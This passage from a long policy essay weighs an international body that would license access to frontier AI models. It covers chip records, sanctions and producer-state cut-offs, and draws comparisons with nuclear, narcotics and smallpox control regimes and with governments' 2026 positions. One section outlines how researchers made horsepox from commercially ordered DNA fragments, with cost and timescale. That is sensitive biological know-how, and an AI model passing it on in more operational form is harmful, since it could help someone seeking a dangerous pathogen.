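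Inspectors could then compare the signed records with the training runs the state had declared. If a data centre is declared to be only answering customers' requests, but the records show thousands of its chips working together on one program for weeks, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy. A gap in the records would also be a reason for inspectors to visit.

Parts of this system already exist. Governments require export licences for advanced chips, and sellers check some buyers. Some current chips can prove to a remote customer that they are genuine and run approved software. But there is no worldwide register, and signed records of whole training runs are still a proposal, as are chips that slow down unless their owner regularly renews a licence and chips that can connect only to a fixed group of others. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their measures are not ready,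 particularly those that require changes to hardware.

Chips already in use would lack the new features, and their owners could run them for years. Expiring licences also create a new dependence, because the issuer could shut down a country's data centres. A dependent state that wants protection from an American cut-off would have little reason to accept chips that Washington, or even an international body, could switch off. It might accept records more readily, since they reveal a breach without giving anyone control over the machines.

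Neither kind of evidence would reveal every hidden use. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and running a stolen model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training one. A state can also bar inspectors from a suspected site, and even the IAEA, which has a legal right to inspect, has missed secret nuclear work.

### Parties outside the system

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no obligations to the oversight body, though national law still prohibits crimes such as breaking into a waterworks. Gomes mentions free programs that let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. Investigators might learn of misuse only after an attack, and might never find out which model the attacker used.

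Member states could prosecute attackers outside the system and require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips. They could also ask model-sharing sites to remove especially dangerous models, but existing copies of those models would remain. The oversight body could do the most good against these attackers by helping approved defenders find and repair flaws sooner.

A state outside the agreement could train a covered model openly and offer it to anyone. Members could refuse to sell it chips or buy its AI services, but they could not demand an inspection. The draft agreement on superintelligence would allow members to attack such a state's facilities as a last resort. Such an attack would be disproportionate for a body that regulates who may use a model, and the threat would probably deter states from joining.

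### A ladder of sanctions

The body would need responses for small breaches as well as serious ones. If its only penalty were to cut off a whole country's access, it would probably overlook most breaches. The following scale of responses is one possibility.

| Step | Example of a breach | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | A utility reports a flaw late | The body |
| Tighter limits and closer monitoring | A support team cannot explain unusual requests | The provider |
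| Suspension | An account shows signs of an attack | The provider |
| Loss of access, or a fine for a developer | A user attacks somebody, or a developer falsifies its logs | The provider, or national authorities |
| Loss of new chips | A state hides a data centre or protects attackers | States that make or export chips |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | A state's conduct threatens international peace | The Council's members |

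The body could carry out the first three steps within hours if the provider cooperated. The higher steps would take much longer because they require decisions by governments. In an emergency the body should be able to skip steps, and a party that corrected its conduct should be able to move back down.

Sanctions should, as far as possible, affect only those who broke the rules. Closing an attacker's account harms few other people, but suspending a developer would cut off every utility that relies on its model. Fining the developer, or ordering it to let inspectors supervise the repair of its safeguards, would usually be better than suspension. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention fining data centres and seizing illicit chips.

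Withholding chips is a sensible way to enforce the conditions on a government that plans to keep expanding its data centres, but it would have little effect on one that shelters a small group of hackers with a downloaded model.

The Security Council could impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. But it would first have to determine that there is a threat to peace, and the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto a decision. Referral to the Council could therefore work against a state that had lost the support of all five.

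### A producer state that orders its company to disobey

Suppose the United States, in a dispute with the utility's country, orders Anthropic to cut off every user there and stop sending logs to the body. Anthropic would almost certainly obey, as it did in June 2026, because its staff and most of its business are subject to American law.

A warning would at least establish that Washington had broken an agreement, which nobody could say in June. The body could then demand reasons and publish the reply. That might embarrass the administration or help its critics in Congress, but it would not restore the account.

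The threat of losing access would be weak, because American users already have the best models. If China barred them from its hosted services, they would hardly notice, and they could still use the Chinese models they had downloaded.

Control over chip supplies gives some governments leverage even over the United States. American companies design most of the leading chips but depend on factories in Taiwan and on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. Together, those three governments could delay American data centres. Doing so would damage some of their own most valuable companies and start a quarrel with a country that helps to defend them, so they would be unlikely to do it for a foreign water utility. The threat would be even weaker against China, because American export controls already restrict its chip supply.

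The United States or China could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself. Members could still fine the disobedient company or exclude it from their markets, but either penalty would punish Anthropic for obeying a law it could not escape. Exclusion would also cut off the members' own utilities from the model.

The body would therefore have to limit the damage in advance. The agreement could require a producer state to name one of a few accepted grounds and give 30 days' notice, except in an emergency. An emergency order would lapse after a week unless the state gave its evidence to a panel. The US government could break these rules too, but an official would have to do so knowingly, and the utility would often have time to finish urgent work. The body could also sign contracts with developers in both producer states, so the utility could switch to another model.

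A stronger safeguard would be to keep an encrypted copy of each approved model in a third country, so that the body could run it if the developer cut off its users. Washington would have to license the export beforehand. It could not easily take the copy back, which is why the utility would want the arrangement and Washington might refuse it. The copy would also give thieves another target. It would fall behind newer models within months, but until then the support team could use it to keep working on the utility's controllers.

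## What international access regimes in other fields have achieved

The IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that can no longer buy it elsewhere. The reserve belongs to one of three regimes that let people use something dangerous under international rules. The other two cover opioid medicines such as morphine, and the smallpox virus. All three regimes are more than forty years old, so each has a record to examine.

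| | Nuclear technology | Controlled medicines | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of access | The state gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection | The government declares its needs in advance | The laboratory is one of two approved sites, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has approved the research |
| Who sets the conditions | Treaty members, the IAEA's 35-state board and supplier states | Treaty members and an expert board | WHO's member states, on expert advice |
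| How breaches come to light | Accounts, inspections and intelligence | Mismatches between importers' and exporters' reports | Inspections every two years, and chance |
| Sanction | Loss of aid and referral to the UN Security Council | Publicity and, at most, a recommended embargo | No formal penalty |

### Nuclear technology

The NPT, whose text is published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is an exchange of promises. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA accounting and inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Every member also promises to export such material, and the equipment for processing it, only where the IAEA can inspect the material. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of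 equipment, materials and information. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, though Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Article IV does not oblige any supplier to sell a reactor to a particular buyer. A similar clause for AI would give the water utility's country a right to peaceful use but would not entitle the utility to an account.

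#### How inspection works

States with nuclear material send the IAEA regular accounts, which inspectors compare with what they find on site. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, some material may be missing. Cameras and seals monitor the material between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

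This method works well for material a state has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors rely on the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives them more information and access to more places. In 2024 it was in force in 137 states with full inspection agreements, and the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. The number was again 75 in 2025, with 63 states still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). States can use nuclear technology before the IAEA reaches this conclusion. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only under voluntary agreements, and the IAEA's findings for them cover selected facilities.

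#### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The IAEA developed the Additional Protocol largely because of its failure in Iraq. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They found no breach, because they checked the material Iraq declared and it was all there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying for years to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had never entered. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract weapons material from its inspected reactor fuel, but the war stopped it. The IAEA's board approved the model protocol in 1997.

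Inspectors found evidence early in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The government refused them access to two suspected waste sites, announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. An agreement with the United States then froze the country's plutonium production for eight years. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and declared in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day.

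Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty does not require a state that leaves to return what it acquired as a member.

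Iran remains a member, but the IAEA can no longer say how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is left or where it is. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

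Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. A year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and in the latest quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

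Iran's government argues that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the country faces military threats, as the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that inspectors have long been ready to return. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot lawfully suspend its agreement under any circumstances. That may be right, but the attackers hit sites Iran had declared to inspectors, which may make other governments hesitate to declare theirs. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors without knowledge of the stockpile. These effects count against the draft agreement on superintelligence, which would allow similar attacks on AI facilities.

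Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them during the 1970s, but nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea tested its first weapon after leaving it. The treaty only partly explains the low number, because American security guarantees and pressure also restrained some states, and many members never wanted a bomb.

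#### Does civilian help spread weapons?

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether civilian nuclear help generally contributes to the spread of weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to obtain a weapon, even when the help seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

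The IAEA provides technical aid as well as carrying out inspections. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied this aid from 1972 onwards and found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received aid related to the fuel cycle. The fuel cycle includes making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use, and some of the same steps can produce material for a bomb.

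Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared states with and without nuclear power programmes. Those with programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also gives the state more to lose from sanctions. It also brings in foreign suppliers and inspectors and attracts intelligence agencies, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues, mainly from the case of Yugoslavia, that civilian cooperation can hold back a weapons programme, partly because scientists with foreign contacts find it easier to leave.

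The studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. A state can sign many cooperation agreements without building a power station. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help. By most counts only about twenty states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a real effect of power programmes could be too small for Miller's comparison to detect.

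The evidence is most worrying for help that brings a state close to making weapons material. The AI equivalent would be giving a user the model's weights or permission to fine-tune it, which deserves more caution than giving them a hosted account. Miller's argument also suggests that the risk of losing supply can restrain a state that depends on it. A hosted model creates more of this dependence than a reactor does, because the provider can end access at any moment.

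When the IAEA's board restricted technical aid to Iran in the mid-2000s, Cuba, Indonesia and other developing countries complained that states were using the aid programme as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to weapons. An AI body that both promoted and policed access would face the same complaint whenever it refused a government access.

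#### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The fuel bank is meant to help a state whose supply fails through no fault of its own. Its 90 tonnes are roughly one full load for a large power reactor. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, and Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the site. A state can receive fuel only if it meets five criteria, which the IAEA publishes:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants;
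- it cannot get fuel from the market, another state or any other source;
- the IAEA's latest report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material;
- the IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there;
- it has a full inspection agreement that will cover the fuel.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The board approved the criteria in advance, so its members do not have to agree on each request during a crisis. The state pays the full cost of replacing the fuel and may use it only in a power reactor. The state may not enrich, reprocess or pass on the fuel without the IAEA's consent.

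An AI body could use the same procedure for the encrypted copies of models it kept in a third country. If a producer state cut off the water utility's access to a model, an official could check a short list of criteria and switch the utility to the stored copy within hours. But the fourth criterion would put the utility at risk, because its access would depend on whether its government had an unresolved dispute with the body, and a hostile member state could try to keep such a dispute open.

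The bank took a long time to set up. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million on condition that the IAEA raised another $100 million, and by May 2009 it had received enough pledges, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The board approved the bank in December 2010, and it began operating nine years later. No state had requested fuel since then, The Astana Times reported in *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may be because the commercial market works well, because the criteria are too narrow to be useful, or because suppliers see less point in a cut-off when the buyer has an alternative. Nobody knows how the bank would perform in a real dispute. Stored uranium stays usable, so the bank loses little by waiting, whereas an AI body would have to keep replacing its stored models.

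### Controlled medicines

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 is supposed to keep opioids out of illegal trade while ensuring that patients can get them. Each government estimates how much of each listed drug its country will need for medicine and research in the following year. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) examines the estimates, can ask for changes, and makes an estimate for any government that does not send one. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the INCB's thirteen members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

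The estimate then limits how much the country may make or import. Each international shipment needs a licence from both governments. If a country has imported more than its estimate allows, the other members must stop exporting the drug to it for the rest of the year. They may make an exception if the country submits a higher estimate, or if the exporting government considers the shipment essential for treating the sick.

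The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) finds most breaches by comparing the trade reports of exporting and importing countries. If a shipment leaves one country but doesn't arrive in the other, the reports don't match. The board can then demand an explanation, tell the other members and, as a last resort, recommend that they stop trading the drugs with the offending country. It has seldom gone beyond the early steps. An embargo would also hurt patients more than the officials or traffickers responsible for the breach.

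The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has repeatedly reported that very little leaks from legal international trade into the illegal market. But the estimates that governments submit to it do not control what doctors and patients do with the drugs, and they do not cover illegal production. The American opioid epidemic began with medicines that companies had made and sold legally, and it became deadlier when users turned to heroin and then to fentanyl from illegal laboratories.

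#### Who gets morphine

The regime has done much worse at getting medicine to patients. In *Alleviating the Access Abyss in Palliative Care and Pain Relief*, the Lancet Commission on pain relief (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017) calculated that 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids were distributed worldwide each year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. More than 25 million people a year died with serious suffering that palliative care could have eased, most of them in poorer countries. At the lowest available prices, enough morphine to close the gap would have cost about $145 million a year.

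This pattern still held in 2021, when median morphine consumption was 63 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones (WHO, 2023, *Left Behind in Pain*).

The convention alone cannot explain this difference, because rich and poor countries follow the same treaty. Poor countries also have fewer doctors, weaker supply chains and less money. Morphine is cheap and out of patent, so companies have little reason to sell it in small markets. In the INCB's surveys, governments have most often blamed a lack of training among health workers and a fear of addiction, and less often burdensome rules, but governments wrote many of those rules and may be reluctant to blame them.

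Drug-control rules can severely restrict medical access, as they did in India. The country grows opium legally for the world's drug makers, so it had the raw material for morphine. But a 1985 narcotics law, passed to carry out India's treaty obligations, imposed long prison sentences and required several licences for each purchase of morphine. Hospitals and pharmacies stopped stocking the drug, and by 1997 medical use had fallen by about 97 per cent. The treaty allowed such harsh rules but did not require them. Uganda, under the same treaty, lets specially trained nurses prescribe morphine and provides it free of charge.

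The system admits few illegal buyers (a low *b* in the earlier calculation) but leaves a very large share of legitimate patients without the drug (a high *a*). The convention makes this outcome likely because it sets an enforceable maximum on imports but no minimum. The INCB can stop exports to a country that imports too much. If a government requests almost no morphine, the board can question the estimate but cannot supply the country's patients.

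An AI body could easily repeat this mistake, because its officials would face blame for approving an attacker, but hardly anyone would hear about a utility that never applied. National agencies that had to confirm applicants might also add their own forms and penalties, as India did.

### Smallpox virus

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them to one of two repositories, which are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian institute in Siberia. A WHO committee reviews every proposal for research with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites every two years. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying the last stocks. Their resolutions carry no penalty for a state that breaks the rules.

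Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, when the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Research at the repositories has contributed to better vaccines and to tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that American regulators approved in 2018. It is hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to WHO's rules, because few people may have tried to obtain the virus.

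The known failures of the smallpox regime happened in places that inspectors did not visit. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that the Soviet Union had produced tonnes of smallpox as a weapon while it hosted one of the repositories. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold room near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. WHO's inspectors had no reason to visit the room because nobody had declared the vials.

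#### The horsepox experiment

In July 2017, Science and other news outlets reported that researchers had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without a sample of it. This showed that keeping smallpox samples in locked freezers might offer little protection. Noyce, Lederman and Evans described their method in January 2018, in *Construction of an Infectious Horsepox Virus Vaccine from Chemically Synthesized DNA Fragments*. Using the virus's published genetic sequence of about 212,000 letters, they ordered ten long pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and put them into cells they had infected with another poxvirus. The cells assembled the pieces into a working virus. The work cost about $100,000 and took about six months.

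The smallpox genome is somewhat shorter than the horsepox genome, and its sequence has been public since the 1990s. WHO's committee concluded that synthesizing horsepox had not needed exceptional skill, money or time. Critics objected that the paper gave others a recipe. The researchers wanted a safer vaccine and argued that virologists already knew the techniques. Evans's laboratory had decades of experience with poxviruses, so a novice would probably have failed, but a state or a trained virologist might have succeeded.

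The smallpox repositories are still worth guarding, because a stolen sample would save an attacker the work of making the virus. But they are no longer the only source of it. Companies that print DNA are now at least as important, since they can refuse orders for smallpox sequences. WHO does not control those companies, and screening rules differ between countries.

### What carries over to software

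*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect and that private companies develop most of it. Hatz replies that a precedent can still be useful when it doesn't fit, because the differences show which methods would fail.

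Accounting for material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not detect the theft of an AI model. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The International Narcotics Control Board's comparison of exports and imports would fail for the same reason. The AI body would need evidence that someone had made or used a copy, such as unusual network traffic or an attack that only a certain model could have planned. Such evidence is weaker than a measured shortfall and usually comes later.

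A multinational body would have more control over hosted AI than nuclear and medical regulators have over the materials they oversee. The IAEA cannot recall uranium from a state that expels its inspectors, and North Korea kept its plutonium after doing so. The INCB likewise cannot recall a shipment of morphine. A hosted user never receives the model, so a state that left the agreement would lose the service at once, though it would keep the answers it had already received. The provider can also record each use, whereas the INCB sees only national totals.

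Training a frontier model is easier to detect than copying one, because it takes a large data centre and many specialised chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. Chip controls could therefore be tighter than nuclear ones. But Iraq hid a large industrial programme partly on a site that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA got its stronger powers only after that failure, so an international AI body would need the right to examine undeclared data centres from the start.

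Substitutes weaken each regime in a different way. Fentanyl lets users avoid the legal opioid trade, but patients still depend on that trade for drugs of known strength. Synthetic DNA could let a skilled group avoid the smallpox repositories, although the group would still have to grow and handle the virus. An open-weight model is a more convenient substitute than either because it requires only hardware and ordinary technical skill.

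The horsepox experiment moved attention from the stored smallpox virus to the firms that supply DNA. Similarly, an AI body that guarded one company's weights would also have to watch who was training an equally capable model. New rules can delay the release of such a model only if they apply to developers before they publish. The body would have less time than WHO has had with smallpox, because the stored virus does not change, while a new open-weight model can match a guarded one within months.

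The failure over morphine has little to do with physical material, so it is the easiest to repeat with software. The AI body could guard against it by publishing how many organisations in each country had applied, how many it had refused and how long they had waited. It should also be required to investigate very low numbers, such as no approved accounts in a country with hundreds of waterworks, just as a health official should ask why a country full of hospitals orders no morphine.

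## Whether states would join and whether the body would decide well

A duty to investigate countries without approved accounts would have little effect unless the states that host frontier models agreed to honour the body's approvals. Supporters of multinational oversight expect states to join because each would receive access to frontier models in return for accepting limits on its own conduct. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain and has kept nearly all its members, despite their complaints about it.

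For the exchange to work with AI, four things would have to be true:

- Dependent states value assured access more than what they would give up for it.
- Producer states gain more from everyone's limits than they lose by sharing control.
- The body delivers the access it promises.
- A state that stays out or breaks the agreement loses something it wants.

### What dependent states would gain

Governments without frontier developers often ask for access. India told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI's benefits should be accessible to all (George, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, 2025). A year later, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Equitable access was one of their main concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation's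 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Many of these countries can already buy frontier AI from a commercial provider, however, so the body would mainly protect them against losing it. Suppose a frontier model is worth *V* a year to a country and the best alternative, perhaps an open-weight model, is worth *W*. The frontier model is unavailable to the country for a share *u* of the year without the agreement and a share *m* with it. Before the cost of the limits, membership is then worth

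(*u* − *m*)(*V* − *W*).

Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for about 19 days in 2026, or 5 per cent of the year. The table uses 5 per cent for countries that developers already serve. The other numbers are invented. *V* is 100, and members still lose access for 1 per cent of the year.

| Country's position without the agreement | Alternative worth 70 | Alternative worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
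| Developers serve it, with interruptions | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Developers do not serve it | 29.7 | 9.9 |

If each country lost the equivalent of 5 a year because of the limits, only countries that developers do not serve would join. Better open-weight models reduce the value of membership for everyone.

The calculation probably understates what governments would pay for security of supply. A cut-off does the most damage during an attack, and governments often pay more than the average loss to insure against rare events. Many countries are also in the lower row for the most useful models. In July, for example, their utilities could buy Fable 5 but not the less restricted Mythos 5.

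Dependent states would also differ in how much they gave up. A state that could not train a frontier model anyway would lose little by promising not to, and would find the inspections and the checks on its data centres' customers more of a burden. A state with its own ambitions would lose much more, and guaranteed access to somebody else's model would be a poor substitute for developing its own. President Macron, for example, told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

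Producer states could share AI's benefits by offering money or computing power as well as access. Money carries no direct risk of being used to hack a waterworks, but the utility would still need a way to find its security flaws and may have nothing better to spend the money on than AI access. A state could keep using computing power after a quarrel with the supplier, but it could also run harmful models on it. Hosted access is the easiest of the three to withdraw, so it is the safest for the supplier to offer but leaves the recipient least secure. A dependent state might therefore reasonably ask for some computing power too, which it would keep if the exchange failed.

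### What producer states would gain

A producer state would give up the power to decide alone who abroad may use its companies' models. Many of the promises it received in return would be worth little at first, because they would come from states that could not build a frontier model. These promises would gain value as the cost of reproducing a given capability fell. But dependent states could help immediately by checking who rents large numbers of chips and prosecuting attackers on their territory.

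Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to national laws alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so verifying compliance probably requires several countries to cooperate. AI can cause harm across borders. Competition between states may lead them to neglect safety. Competition makes an agreement more useful but also harder to reach. If the United States restricted a hosted model while a Chinese company published an equally capable one, American developers would lose customers and attackers would hardly be hindered. Each producer state therefore gains much from joining an agreement only if the other joins too.

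#### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, giving governments an opportunity to state their positions. France, which held the presidency, invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also spoke.

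The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. The Center on International Cooperation quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

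The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the government statements, and the call for licensing described in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

| Speaker | Main points |
|---|---|
| United States | Dialogue without global governance; rapid progress is no reason for a pause |
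| China | International cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security |
| France | Common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI |
| Britain | Safe systems, transparent companies and better preparation for accidents |
| Russia | Human control under rules set by each state; talks between governments, by consensus |
| Yoshua Bengio | Licensing of frontier AI, shared incident reports and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
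| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for capability and risk, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; verification; common tests; notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Disclosure of incidents, with full records of what AI agents did, and wider use of open-source AI |

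None of these requests would give an international body the power to decide who may use a model. Altman's secure channels come closest to helping the water utility, because they would include operators of critical infrastructure. The utility would learn about flaws others had found, but it would not get access to the model to look for more itself.

China has expressed more support for a new institution than the United States has. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls. But that call commits China to little, since its draft export controls would leave decisions about Chinese technology with its own commerce ministry, and it has not publicly offered to let foreigners decide who may use a Chinese model.

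#### Britain's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the General Assembly to put AI at the centre of that presidency and to work towards common principles and standards that would secure the necessary transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Burnham linked this access to preparedness and safe development, so he probably meant access for people who examine models, which is different from the access a utility wants.

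On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

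According to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites *The Economist*, Britain hopes to mediate between Washington and Beijing, and Burnham has conceded that it will not be easy to agree controls acceptable to both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, also lists pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as difficulties. A minister said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the British government will publish its detailed priorities only after the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

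On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Security Council to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Such a framework could eventually provide the inspectors an access body would need, but it does not settle who would have to obey them.

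#### Would a great power give up an advantage?

History gives some reason to take producer states' reluctance seriously. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A government can give up a weapon more easily if another one does the same job. A model that finds flaws in an opponent's networks may have no substitute.

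States' reluctance to join is a more serious problem for a worldwide halt than for regulated access. Under regulated access, the United States and China could keep building frontier models and using them in their own armed forces. They would share control only over approved foreigners' use of the models.

Even that might cost them a military advantage. If the utility and thousands of others repaired their systems, they would fix some of the flaws that American and Chinese intelligence services may rely on. Inspectors who tested a hosted model would also learn roughly what its military version could do. A producer state could hide some of this by keeping military models outside the agreement, but helping foreigners repair their systems would still make those systems harder to enter.

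Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military implications. As with regulated access, the leading powers keep the technology while other states accept limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this option may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, and they think it is too soon to tell whether it is more feasible than verified restrictions or an international monopoly.

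The United States and China have reached agreements where neither had to give up much. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

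These agreements show that rivals can still make some deals. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers could rent computing power. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington was therefore withholding access to keep its lead, but an exchange would require it to offer access in return for limits. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

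As of December 2026, then, the American government does not believe that it would gain more than it gave up. Losing foreign sales might change that view, especially if allies moved to Chinese models, and so might a disaster. In July Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, pointed out that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after the world saw what the bombs could do (The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026)). But a disaster could also make governments less willing to share, as the alarm over Fable 5 did in June.

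The United States would find a narrower commitment easier to accept. It could issue long-term export licences for foreign defenders of water, power and hospitals, and promise to give notice and reasons before withdrawing them. It would not have to accept a general system of AI governance, and American developers could sell a more dependable service. The other states would have a say only over those licences.

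### Whether the body could keep its side of the bargain

A dependent state might have to pass new laws and admit inspectors before any of its utilities received an account. If a producer state later cut off the service, the dependent state would already have disclosed the contents of its data centres. It would have reason to doubt the bargain, because many poorer countries think they received less from the nuclear bargain than they were promised.

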